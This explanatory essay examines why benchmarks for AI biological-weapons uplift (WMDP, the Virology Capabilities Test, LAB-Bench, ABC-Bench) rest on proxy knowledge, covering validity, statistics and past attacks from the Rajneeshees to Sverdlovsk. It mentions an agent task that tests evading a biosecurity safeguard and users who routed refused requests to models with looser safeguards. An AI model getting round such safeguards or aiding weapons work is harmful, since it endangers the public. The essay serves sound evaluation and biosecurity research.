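# Why benchmarks for AI biological-weapons uplift rest on proxy knowledge rather than observed attacks

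## What uplift means and how benchmarks test for it

AI developers and governments test whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, would help someone make or use a biological weapon. This help is called uplift, meaning how much better a person can do a harmful task with an AI model than with their existing tools alone. Most of the testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. A developer can therefore repeat a benchmark cheaply with each new model, and outsiders can compare results across companies. Much of the biology involved is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge is useful in medical research and could help an attacker.

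Developers use these tests because their safety policies tie safeguards and release decisions to the results. For example, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and a red result calls for suspending development or deployment. Regulators are interested because the law has begun to require this kind of assessment. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note in *BioTIER* that European Union duties for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025 and put pressure on companies to standardise their risk analysis.

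### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift compares how often people of a certain kind succeed at a task with the model (p₁) to how often the same kind of people succeed without it, usually with only the internet (p₀, the baseline). It can be expressed as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes controlled studies that make this comparison by having some participants work with the model while others work with existing tools such as internet search.

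In a hypothetical example, 1% of people complete a hard task using the internet alone and 4% complete it with a model's help. The difference is three percentage points and 96% of people still fail, so a company could truthfully report that its model barely changed the outcome. It could also truthfully report that the model quadrupled the chance of success.

The difference is the better guide to how many extra successes to expect (30 more for every 1,000 people who try). The ratio shows how much the model changed people's success rate relative to their baseline, but a few participants can shift it a lot when the baseline is near zero. If 2% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the ratio would have halved. A high baseline also limits the ratio, which cannot exceed 1 ÷ p₀ because no success rate exceeds 100%.

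The ceiling has caused confusion. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined a trial that Anthropic ran with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times an internet-only baseline of 25%. If scores stopped at 100%, the largest possible ratio would be four and the threshold would be out of reach, but the document that Anthropic published with the model gave neither the range of the scale nor the marking scheme.

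A model's correct answer to an alarming question is not necessarily uplift. If a person could find the same answer with a short search, the baseline success rate without the model already reflects that, and the model adds almost nothing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) makes this point about models that look up their answers, since a person could use the search tool directly. But if the answer is scattered across a dozen specialist papers, a novice may never piece it together, even though all of it is public. A model that assembles the answer, or corrects the novice's misreading of it, could add a lot. Determining how much requires comparing what people actually achieve with and without the model.

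A benchmark score alone does not measure uplift. Uplift compares a person who has the model with a similar person who lacks it, while a benchmark tests the model by itself and usually compares its score with an expert's. A model that outscores virologists might greatly help a beginner, or the beginner might not know what to ask or might be unable to carry out the answer.

### Criterion and validity

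In educational and psychological testing, the criterion is the real outcome that a test is meant to predict. For a written driving test, the criterion is whether new drivers later have accidents, and for a test of biological uplift, it is whether a biological attack succeeds.

Content validity is how well a test's questions cover everything that matters. A written driving test with forty questions on road signs and none on stopping distances has low content validity, even if each question is well worded. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. If learners can pass by memorising a leaked answer key, or fail because they read slowly, their marks partly reflect something other than knowledge of the rules.

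Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with the real outcome they are meant to predict. A licensing authority can check it by following several thousand new drivers and seeing whether those with high marks on the driving test crash less often. External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the study. A pattern found among city drivers in dry weather might not hold on mountain roads in winter.

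Designers of biological tests have nothing comparable to the licensing authority's accident records, so arguments that a particular benchmark is good rest mainly on content and construct validity.

### Knowledge questions

Multiple-choice quizzes are the least realistic tests and the cheapest to run. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, at a cost of more than $200,000. The paper reported 1,520 biology questions, but Ho and Berg counted 1,273 a year later.

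The writers began with threat models, which describe who might attack, with what skills and resources, and by what general route. From these they worked out what an attacker might need to know (the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark uses a similar method, with a more detailed list of activities). At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

Because publishing hazardous knowledge would have helped attackers, Li and colleagues collected proxy questions, which are safer questions whose answers they take as a sign that a model has dangerous knowledge. The questions cover topics that are precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues had some evidence that the proxies work. Reviewers had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and Li and colleagues later tested two openly available models on them, before and after a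 procedure to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. In both cases, accuracy on the private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that two models scored similarly on public questions and on more sensitive questions in the same format.

A model's WMDP score is the share of multiple-choice questions it answers correctly, and blind guessing earns 25%. Ho and Berg took their expert comparison from later studies. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that by 2025 several models matched or exceeded expert level on the biology part.

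There are reasons to discount those scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% without any knowledge of biology. This is a plain failure of construct validity, so they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. The baseline problem also arises. Li and colleagues say that some topics consist mainly of knowledge a low-skilled person could readily find through routine online sources. Ho and Berg think many items resemble science quiz questions, possibly because the benchmark was also meant to help researchers delete knowledge from models.

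### Laboratory troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical work. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments in the lab, and many include images. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety built the test with 57 expert virologists, and the 2025 version had 322 questions, as AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported when the test was released.

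*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a format for fixed question sets in which the model must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, which makes guessing much less effective. Tossing a coin for each statement would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The experts who provided the study's human comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

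On the VCT, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. This gap is between a model and experts, not between two groups of novices. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

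Those figures are now out of date, and the test has since changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions, 172 of which need images, so a current score is not exactly comparable to one from 2025. An unreleased model scored higher on the VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested. On a companion set of 100 text-only questions about work with human pathogens, *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores between 48.3% and 61%, all above the human-expert reference.

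Some models complicate such comparisons by refusing to answer dual-use questions. If a tester counts each refusal as a zero, the score reflects how often the model refuses as well as its ability. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related tests, yet scored higher than the unreleased model on those they answered. Marshall and colleagues measure refusal separately, with a benchmark of 542 prompts.

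Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP. Its questions draw on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice or from colleagues and find hard to put into words, and its writers aimed for questions that an internet search would not answer. Specialists with a search engine score only 22.1%, so a model could provide uplift by adding something that the internet does not already supply. It is less clear how much tacit skill written questions can capture, and they presumably cannot test manual technique. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it too is a proxy.

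### Research tasks

The research organisation FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in 2024 to test whether models could help with ordinary biology tasks such as finding papers, reading figures, handling DNA sequences and planning experiments. It was not designed as a weapons test, but developers borrowed parts of it for risk assessment because an attacker would need some of the same skills.

One borrowed part, ProtocolQA, has 82 multiple-choice questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the question writers altered or removed a step in published laboratory protocols and described what would go wrong; the model has to identify the correction. Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could download the correct protocol, which makes it hard to say what a good score implies about uplift. They also doubt that artificial errors resemble the ones people make in the lab.

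The human scores that Ho and Berg use for comparison come from the original LAB-Bench paper. Models have since passed the human level on its cloning questions, though *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier caution about how that human comparison was made. Several other parts of LAB-Bench are close to saturation, where most strong models score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

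LABBench2, the replacement, has more than 1,900 tasks. Contracted biologists who hold doctorates or are working towards them wrote most of the literature and protocol questions, and other experts reviewed them over several rounds. An in-house biologist wrote templates for the sequence tasks, which the team expanded into 400 questions. Models now have to produce an answer instead of choosing one, and a program checks whether their molecular designs would work.

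Accuracy on Laurent and colleagues' version of LAB-Bench was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. The models were the same and the skills broadly similar, so much of the apparent mastery of LAB-Bench must have come from its easier format, which provided answer choices and the relevant figure or sequence with each question. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their version still leaves out physical laboratory work and the weeks of repeated attempts that real projects take.

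### Agent tasks

An agent is a model that can use software, run code and search the web over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio and the research group Active Site, tests agents on three tasks that combine biology with programming. The first two, designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot, are routine in molecular biology. The third tests whether an agent can get around a biosecurity safeguard. A program checks each finished product against criteria the designers set beforehand, so the score does not depend on a grader's opinion.

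Liu and colleagues describe their human comparison group in unusual detail. They recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of Python programming. Each had up to five hours per task and could not use AI, and together they spent 175 hours. Their average scores, out of 1, were 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on the safeguard task and 0.20 on the robot task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs of the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same on fragment design.

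Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but only nine to thirteen people supplied the human scores for each task. When most people fail and a few do well, the median is also a lower bar than the average. Three of the eight models refused every attempt at the safeguard task, so the claim for that task can rest only on the models that answered. The tasks also have limited content validity because, as Liu and colleagues say, they do not cover every step of the pathway the researchers have in mind.

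One task was also tested in a real laboratory. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote code for a laboratory robot while a person passed back error messages, and the robot assembled the intended DNA in all three experiments. The model did better there than in simulation, perhaps because in simulation it often failed to check its own work. This is useful evidence that the robot score reflects a practical skill, but the test covered a standard procedure with a commercial kit, in an equipped laboratory with someone on hand.

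### Studies with people

Two other families of tests study human participants. In graded planning studies, participants write plans for a hypothetical attack, with or without a model, and specialists grade the plans. In wet-lab trials, participants do physical laboratory work, also with or without a model. Both can supply the p₁ and p₀ in the definition of uplift, although a plan's grade does not directly measure success in carrying it out.

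Marshall and colleagues describe uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and developers cannot easily repeat one for every new model. In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed published biological-risk evaluations and found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

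## The argument that test designers must rely on proxy knowledge

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) write that, to their knowledge, nobody involved in building benchmarks has developed, planned or executed a biological attack, either for a state or independently. Their paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, describes the first stage of a benchmark on bacterial weapons, but they treat this lack of experience as a limit on the whole field. They conclude that designers must rely on "proxy knowledge of past cases and deductive reasoning".

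Designers may not understand the danger well enough to test for it. A benchmark is informative only if current knowledge of biological weapons is good enough to predict how AI would change the way people acquire and use them. An attacker might think of a route that no designer considered, and might have stronger personal or ideological reasons than a designer to look for one. Ackerman and colleagues still think benchmarks are worth building, but they recommend combining them with red teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get harmful help from a model.

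They make the argument in a few sentences and leave some steps unstated. A fuller version looks like this:

1. Nobody who designs these tests has first-hand experience of a biological attack.
2. No outcomes of AI-assisted attacks are available to compare with test scores.
3. Law and ethics forbid anyone to produce those outcomes on purpose.
4. Therefore nobody can measure the criterion validity of the tests.

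### Two meanings of "proxy"

Ackerman and colleagues use "proxy" to mean the knowledge from past cases and deduction that a test designer uses in place of experience of an attack. In the name of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, the word refers instead to the safer questions put to the model.

A test can have one kind of proxy without the other. A government could authorise a team to write openly dangerous questions and secretly test models on them. The questions would no longer be proxies, but the team would still rely on past cases and deduction. Conversely, a retired weapons scientist could draw on personal experience to write proxy questions that are safe to publish.

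Testers can check a proxy question more easily than they can check a designer's knowledge. Li and colleagues checked WMDP's public questions by comparing scores on them with scores on questions withheld as too sensitive, and found that the scores were similar. But the same pool of writers produced both sets. If those writers had all overestimated the importance of one step in an attack, both sets would contain the mistake and the scores would still be similar.

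### What first-hand experience would add

The claim that no designer has such experience is hard to verify. Anyone who had worked on an attack would have good reasons to keep quiet, which is presumably why Ackerman and colleagues say only that they know of nobody. Their wording also doesn't clearly cover a scientist who spent a career in a state weapons programme whose weapons were never used. Some former programme scientists have spoken publicly about their work, so a benchmark team could in principle consult one.

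A veteran of this kind could probably improve a test's content validity. Published histories tend to record what a programme achieved, while someone who worked there may remember which steps took the longest, which published methods failed in practice and what colleagues had to show each other in person. A designer could then write more questions about those difficulties.

But one veteran would know only part of the work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, told the news outlet Semafor in 2023 that each step requires different, highly trained experts, including specialists in the particular pathogen. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* also reports her view that a model cannot replicate the practical wisdom people gain in a laboratory. If she is right, a test that relied on one veteran would cover only that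 person's specialty in detail.

The veteran would also know little about a novice using AI. State programmes had staff, money, equipment and official protection. A novice working alone has none of these, and no experienced colleague to ask when an experiment fails. A model might fill that role well or badly, and the veteran would have no way of telling which from a career in a weapons programme. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read transcripts of novices' conversations with models in a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire.

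Some dangers may lie outside everyone's experience. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a language model trained partly on genomic data might spot biological threats that humans miss. Even former weapons scientists could not write test questions about threats that no human has thought of.

Ackerman and colleagues also doubt that attackers know more than specialists. They recruited people who had assessed biological threats for governments or studied past cases, and they expect these people to have broader and deeper knowledge than most attackers. This is plausible, because an attacker may know a single attempt well while an analyst can compare several. It weakens the case for judging a designer's knowledge against first-hand experience.

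### Whether any real outcomes exist

Published reporting up to early October 2026 appears to describe no confirmed biological attack in which an AI model helped. Enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a September 2026 New York Times analysis, states that AI has not yet enabled a lone user to make deadly pathogens. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* covers only AI agents, and finds no public evidence that an agent has independently started a weapons project, created a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory or released such a pathogen.

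The nearest thing to field data is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports five biological cases, all involving research that could support weapons development.

A tester could not record any of the five cases as a success or a failure. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. It banned the accounts, so it cannot know what the users would have achieved with continued access. In one case, a bird flu project at an early planning stage, Anthropic estimated that Claude had provided only limited uplift. This was the company's own judgement, made without a comparison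 group.

The cases also show that real outcomes would be hard to interpret. In one, users reached Claude through a platform that sent rejected requests to other models with looser safeguards. If that project had ended in an attack, it would have been unclear which model's test score to compare with the result. The users were also scientists, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that Anthropic suspected them of having government or military links or of hiding their location and identity. Their results would therefore be poor evidence about novices.

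Another possible case is a California lawsuit alleging that a woman used ChatGPT to plan her husband's poisoning with a toxic plant. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that prosecutors dropped the criminal charges for lack of evidence. The allegation is unproven, and a domestic poisoning would be a poor guide to the attacks benchmark designers have in mind.

Governments may hold evidence that the public does not, such as knowledge of a foiled plot or of a state programme that uses AI. Barnett and Thiergart point out that information about the most that states can do is classified. Secret cases might help a government check its own tests, but they would not help the designers of a public benchmark, and there would probably be too few of them to support reliable statistics.

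Even a confirmed attack would be hard to interpret. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* notes that investigators would have to establish whether the attack would have happened without AI. The paper's guess is that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help, which would make the model's contribution hard to prove. Investigators spent years on the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and on the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, even without having to determine what a chatbot had contributed.

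### What law and ethics rule out

The most direct way to obtain the missing data would be to recruit people who wanted to carry out an attack, give half of them an AI model and count the successes in each group. This experiment would be indefensible. Stopping it before anyone released a weapon would prevent casualties, but successful participants would still have made a weapon and learned how to make another.

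International law also forbids it, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and obliges them to prevent such work on their territory. The Convention allows work with biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so researchers can study harmless laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work, as they already do in wet-lab trials. These trials can provide a substitute criterion, though a participant who completes a laboratory task has done much less than an attacker would need to do.

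These restrictions prevent deliberate experiments, but if criminals or states carried out AI-assisted attacks, researchers could lawfully study what happened, as historians study earlier attacks. The shortage of data would then ease.

### Why nobody can calculate the correlation

Suppose that a researcher has benchmark scores for n models and wants to know whether they agree with real outcomes. The researcher writes xᵢ for the score of model i, and sets yᵢ to 1 if someone used that model in a successful attack and to 0 if nobody did. A common measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1:

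r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ is the average score, ȳ is the average outcome and Σ is the sum over all models. If no model has contributed to an attack, every yᵢ is 0 and so is ȳ. Every yᵢ − ȳ is then 0, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both 0 and r is undefined.

With no attacks in the data, the correlation between benchmark scores and attacks is undefined, which is different from zero. Researchers could find a correlation of zero only if outcomes varied but did not rise or fall with the scores. Neither critics nor developers can therefore use the absence of attacks to prove whether benchmarks work.

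A single attack would be enough to calculate r, the correlation between benchmark scores and successful attacks, but would not make it much more useful. Suppose five models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If an attacker succeeded with the highest-scoring model, r would be 0.71. With the middle model it would be 0, and with the lowest-scoring model it would be −0.71. Whether the benchmark seemed to work would depend on one person's choice of model, perhaps based on price or on which model refused least often.

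The lack of known attacks also puts no limit on how likely an attempt is to succeed, because nobody knows how many people have tried. If 300 similar people had tried independently with AI and all had failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on their chance of success would be about 1%. After ten failures, the limit would be about 26%. If nobody had tried, there would be no basis for excluding any success rate.

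SecureBio builds benchmarks and so has an interest in defending them, but it accepts in its article that the link between test performance and potential harm is poorly understood.

### Missing experience and missing outcomes

The argument begins with the designers' lack of experience, but its conclusion would hold even if every designer were a veteran of a weapons programme, because there would still be no attack outcomes to compare with the scores. Veterans would probably write better questions, but they could not find out which questions predicted success.

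Test designers with no experience of biological attacks would be in a much stronger position if they had data on the outcomes of past attacks. A bank employee who has never missed a loan payment can build a good credit score because the bank has records of who repaid. Some of the employee's ideas about risky borrowers will be wrong, but the employee can find the errors by checking the records. With several hundred attack outcomes, the designers of a biological benchmark could likewise drop the questions that failed to predict success and give more weight to the ones that did.

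The lack of attack outcomes is therefore a more serious problem than designers' inexperience. It also makes that inexperience more harmful, because no later evidence will correct a designer's mistakes. The remedies Ackerman and colleagues propose mainly address inexperience. Specialists and red teams can suggest questions that other designers would miss, but they cannot show whether a high score on those questions correlates with success in an attack.

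### How other fields check their tests

Car safety engineers aren't expected to have survived a serious crash themselves, but they have plenty of data on crash outcomes. They crash cars carrying dummies under controlled conditions, and researchers can use records of real accidents to check whether the cars that did well in those tests protect people better on the road.

In penetration testing, a company hires security specialists to carry out real attacks on its own computer systems, and they see at once whether a break-in has worked. Criminal attacks also provide evidence. Anthropic describes intrusions that people carried out with Claude's help, including one in which the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours. Anthropic has to estimate what the attackers would have managed without AI, but it can examine actual attacks.

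Nuclear safety is a closer comparison, because severe reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much by counting them. Engineers instead divide a possible accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and estimate the chance of each step from operating records and tests. If each pump fails one time in 100 when needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. The assumption of independence can be badly wrong, as it was at Fukushima in 2011, when one tsunami disabled most of the plant's backup generators.

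Biological testers could use a similar method and measure the steps of an attack separately, with harmless substitutes where necessary. Like the engineers, they would have trouble treating the steps as independent, since a person who manages one difficult step is more likely to manage the next. They would also have far fewer records of how often each step fails, especially for novices. And an attacker who finds one route too difficult can try another, a problem engineers don't face when they analyze the failure of a pump.

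In its article, SecureBio compares benchmarks to the test-tube studies that come between theoretical reasoning and full clinical trials in drug development. The comparison holds for cost, since SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large enough uplift study costs millions. But drug developers eventually learn whether a drug worked in patients, and can then check which of their early tests gave misleading results. People who test AI for biological-weapons uplift can check their benchmarks only against what a laboratory trial can measure.

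### Whether testers must outperform attackers

Ackerman and colleagues also draw on Barnett and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for the premise that an evaluation depends on evaluators being at least as good as potential attackers at identifying malicious uses. Barnett and Thiergart's own version is stricter, requiring evaluators to outperform attackers and to be able to identify every route attackers could exploit.

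They set the standard this high because they want to be able to conclude that a model does not increase the risk if testers try to misuse it and fail. An attacker needs only one workable route, so that conclusion is sound only if the testers have found them all.

Testers can badly underestimate what a more skilful user could get from a model, as happened with a computer security benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart describe. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. After another team built better supporting software around it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

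Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs who lack resources and expertise, but might not match a state. Evaluators can also have advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. But if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it, attackers have nearly the same access.

The premise is too strict for other uses of a test. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has that ability, even if the testers failed to consider many other tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept this when they say that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do. An incomplete test cannot rule out dangers it doesn't cover, but a developer can still use it to compare two models or to notice rapid improvement.

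However, a lower bound applies only to the task that the testers set. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far an ability seen in one setting will carry over to another. If a model answers troubleshooting questions well, a developer can conclude that it would help an attacker only by assuming that the questions resemble the problems an attacker would face. That assumption rests on the designers' proxy knowledge.

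*Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, argues that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development should halt if the justification is inadequate. Developers could defend a biological benchmark with case histories, expert review and laboratory results, but not with attack outcomes, so no biological benchmark could pass if regulators insisted on them. A workable rule would have to specify how much indirect evidence is enough.

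## What past biological attacks can and cannot teach

Past cases are the part of proxy knowledge closest to observation, but there are few of them. Most of what experts believe about who can make a biological weapon comes from three campaigns by groups or individuals and a handful of state programmes. Those responsible ranged from a commune with a medical clinic to a superpower that employed tens of thousands of people in its programme. Outsiders usually found out late, either by accident or because someone confessed.

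### The Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984

In September and October 1984, at least 751 people fell ill with salmonella poisoning after eating or working at restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon. Members of a nearby religious commune, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, had contaminated the food as a trial run for keeping townspeople from voting in a November election. The commune had a clinic with its own laboratory and a nurse who ran its medical services, but nothing resembling a weapons programme. Nobody died, although *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a 2025 review of the case, describes a pregnant woman and her newborn who barely survived.

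*Intentional Restaurant Salad Bar Contamination* (Török et al., 1997) explains why health investigators wrongly rejected sabotage after considering it early on. Nobody had claimed responsibility or made demands, and the investigators could see no motive. They thought a saboteur would strike once and not risk coming back, and they knew of no similar earlier event. These were sensible inferences from the cases they knew.

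More than a year later, officers working on a separate criminal investigation found a matching strain of the bacterium in the commune's laboratory. Members of the commune testified, and two pleaded guilty in 1986. The testimony was too imprecise to match particular acts to particular illnesses. It is also unclear why a few restaurant employees fell ill before any known exposure among their customers, though perhaps an earlier attempt had mostly failed. Health officials circulated their findings among themselves but did not publish them in a journal until 1997, apparently because they feared imitators.

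### Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with thousands of members and a great deal of money, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. Its recruits included science graduates, and the leader of its biological work had studied virology in graduate school. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

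Much of what outsiders know about Aum's biological programme comes from police searches of its premises after the subway attack and from what members later told police, courts and researchers. Neighbours complained in 1993 about a smell from an Aum building in Tokyo, but the authorities did not connect it with a biological release at the time.

Accounts differ on how many biological attacks Aum attempted and on why they failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the specialist whom Semafor interviewed, compares Aum with four state programmes in a book discussed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). She attributes much of Aum's failure to poor organisation and lost know-how. For example, the group set back its work when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, suspects that she goes too far in likening Aum's management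 to the Soviet Union's.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two United States senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After an investigation of more than eight years, the US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had worked with anthrax for decades and could use an excellent laboratory.

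Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A committee of the US National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and some of his colleagues never accepted that he was responsible. If the Department of Justice was right about Ivins, the case is evidence about a highly trained insider, but otherwise nobody knows what training or resources the attacker had.

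### State programmes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later spent two years in Kazakhstan studying the programme and interviewed former participants.

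Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet programme succeeded. One defector said it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes rigid planning, rivalry and faked results, and Alex Spelling writes that the weapons fell short of expectations given the time and money spent.

The United States ran a biological weapons programme for almost three decades before it renounced such weapons. According to Philip Egert's review, it built complete research, production and testing facilities but never produced a weapon that suited its military doctrine. Iraq chose staff for their loyalty to the ruling party and lost much of its scientific expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also counts South Africa's programme as a failure, but Hymans points out that its main task was to develop assassination weapons, which death squads used extensively.

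Hymans complains that the book never defines success, a gap that the South African case exposes and that matters most for Sverdlovsk. Armies want weapons that are precise, predictable and safe for their own troops, while a terrorist may want none of those things. A programme that failed by military standards could still have been capable of mass murder. Hymans argues that in different weather the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands of people, years before the Soviet Union had a weapon its generals would have called finished.

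### Counting incidents

Famous cases are a poor sample because people remember them for being unusual. In *Pick Your POICN*, Binder and Ackerman (2021) complain that most scholarship on unconventional terrorism relies on theorising or a handful of prominent cases. At START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, they helped build an alternative, a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents involving non-state actors. It includes failed attempts and plots as well as completed attacks, according to START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*.

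Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those used a biological agent, less than one a year worldwide. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin (a poison that a living thing produces) rather than a living organism.

These totals depend on what the researchers chose to include. The database starts in 1990, so it leaves out the Rajneeshee poisonings, the largest case by number of people made ill. It also covers only events with a possible ideological motive. Four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 were plainly criminal, so Binder leaves them out. He has started a separate database of criminal events, in which nine of 48 attacks or attempts were biological.

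Information about the attackers is limited. In a companion database of 541 people who pursued or used such weapons, Binder could not establish the education of 393. More than a third of those with a known location operated in the United States, a share he attributes mainly to the country's relatively open courts. His team worked only from public sources and did not interview investigators or offenders. Binder thinks interviews with offenders could improve the data considerably, but they would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

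Abandoned plots are especially hard to count. Binder knows of 32, across all types of weapon, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. He suggests that failed and abandoned plots may be better evidence of terrorists' abilities than successful attacks are. But someone who read about pathogens for a month, got stuck and gave up would probably not appear in any database. This is a serious gap for the study of AI uplift, because a model might make the most difference to such people, by answering the question that would otherwise have made them give up.

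Some attacks may also have passed for natural disease. *Planning against Biological Terrorism*, a review of 1,099 outbreak investigations that US federal epidemiologists conducted between 1988 and 1999, reports that 41 of them never identified the cause. Nothing suggests that many of these were attacks. Investigators can also identify the microbe without realizing that someone spread it deliberately, as happened in Oregon.

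### What ten failures would show

Suppose ten groups try to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon and all ten fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰.

To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, a statistician looks for the value of p at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

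(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures out of ten are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. If one attempt in ten succeeded on average, ten failures in a row would still occur about 35% of the time. An expert who concluded from ten failures that such attacks almost never work would be going well beyond the evidence.

Disputes about what counts as success, like the one over Sverdlovsk, can also change the upper limit considerably. If the expert counted one of the ten cases as a success, the limit would rise from 26% to about 39%.

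### Why real attempts are neither comparable nor independent

The calculation gives every group the same chance of success, but a nurse in a commune, a government microbiologist and a Soviet ministry had different chances and different aims. The Rajneeshees wanted to make voters ill for a day or two, so the fact that no one died is weak evidence of what a group that wanted to kill could have done.

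Mixing such different actors can hide a serious danger. If nine of the ten attempts came from novices with no chance of success and one came from an insider with a 50% chance, there would be a 50% chance that all ten failed. The 26% limit would still hold for the average chance of success, which is 5%, but it would be far too low for the insider. Test designers usually want to know about one kind of attacker, and the record may contain a single case of that kind or none.

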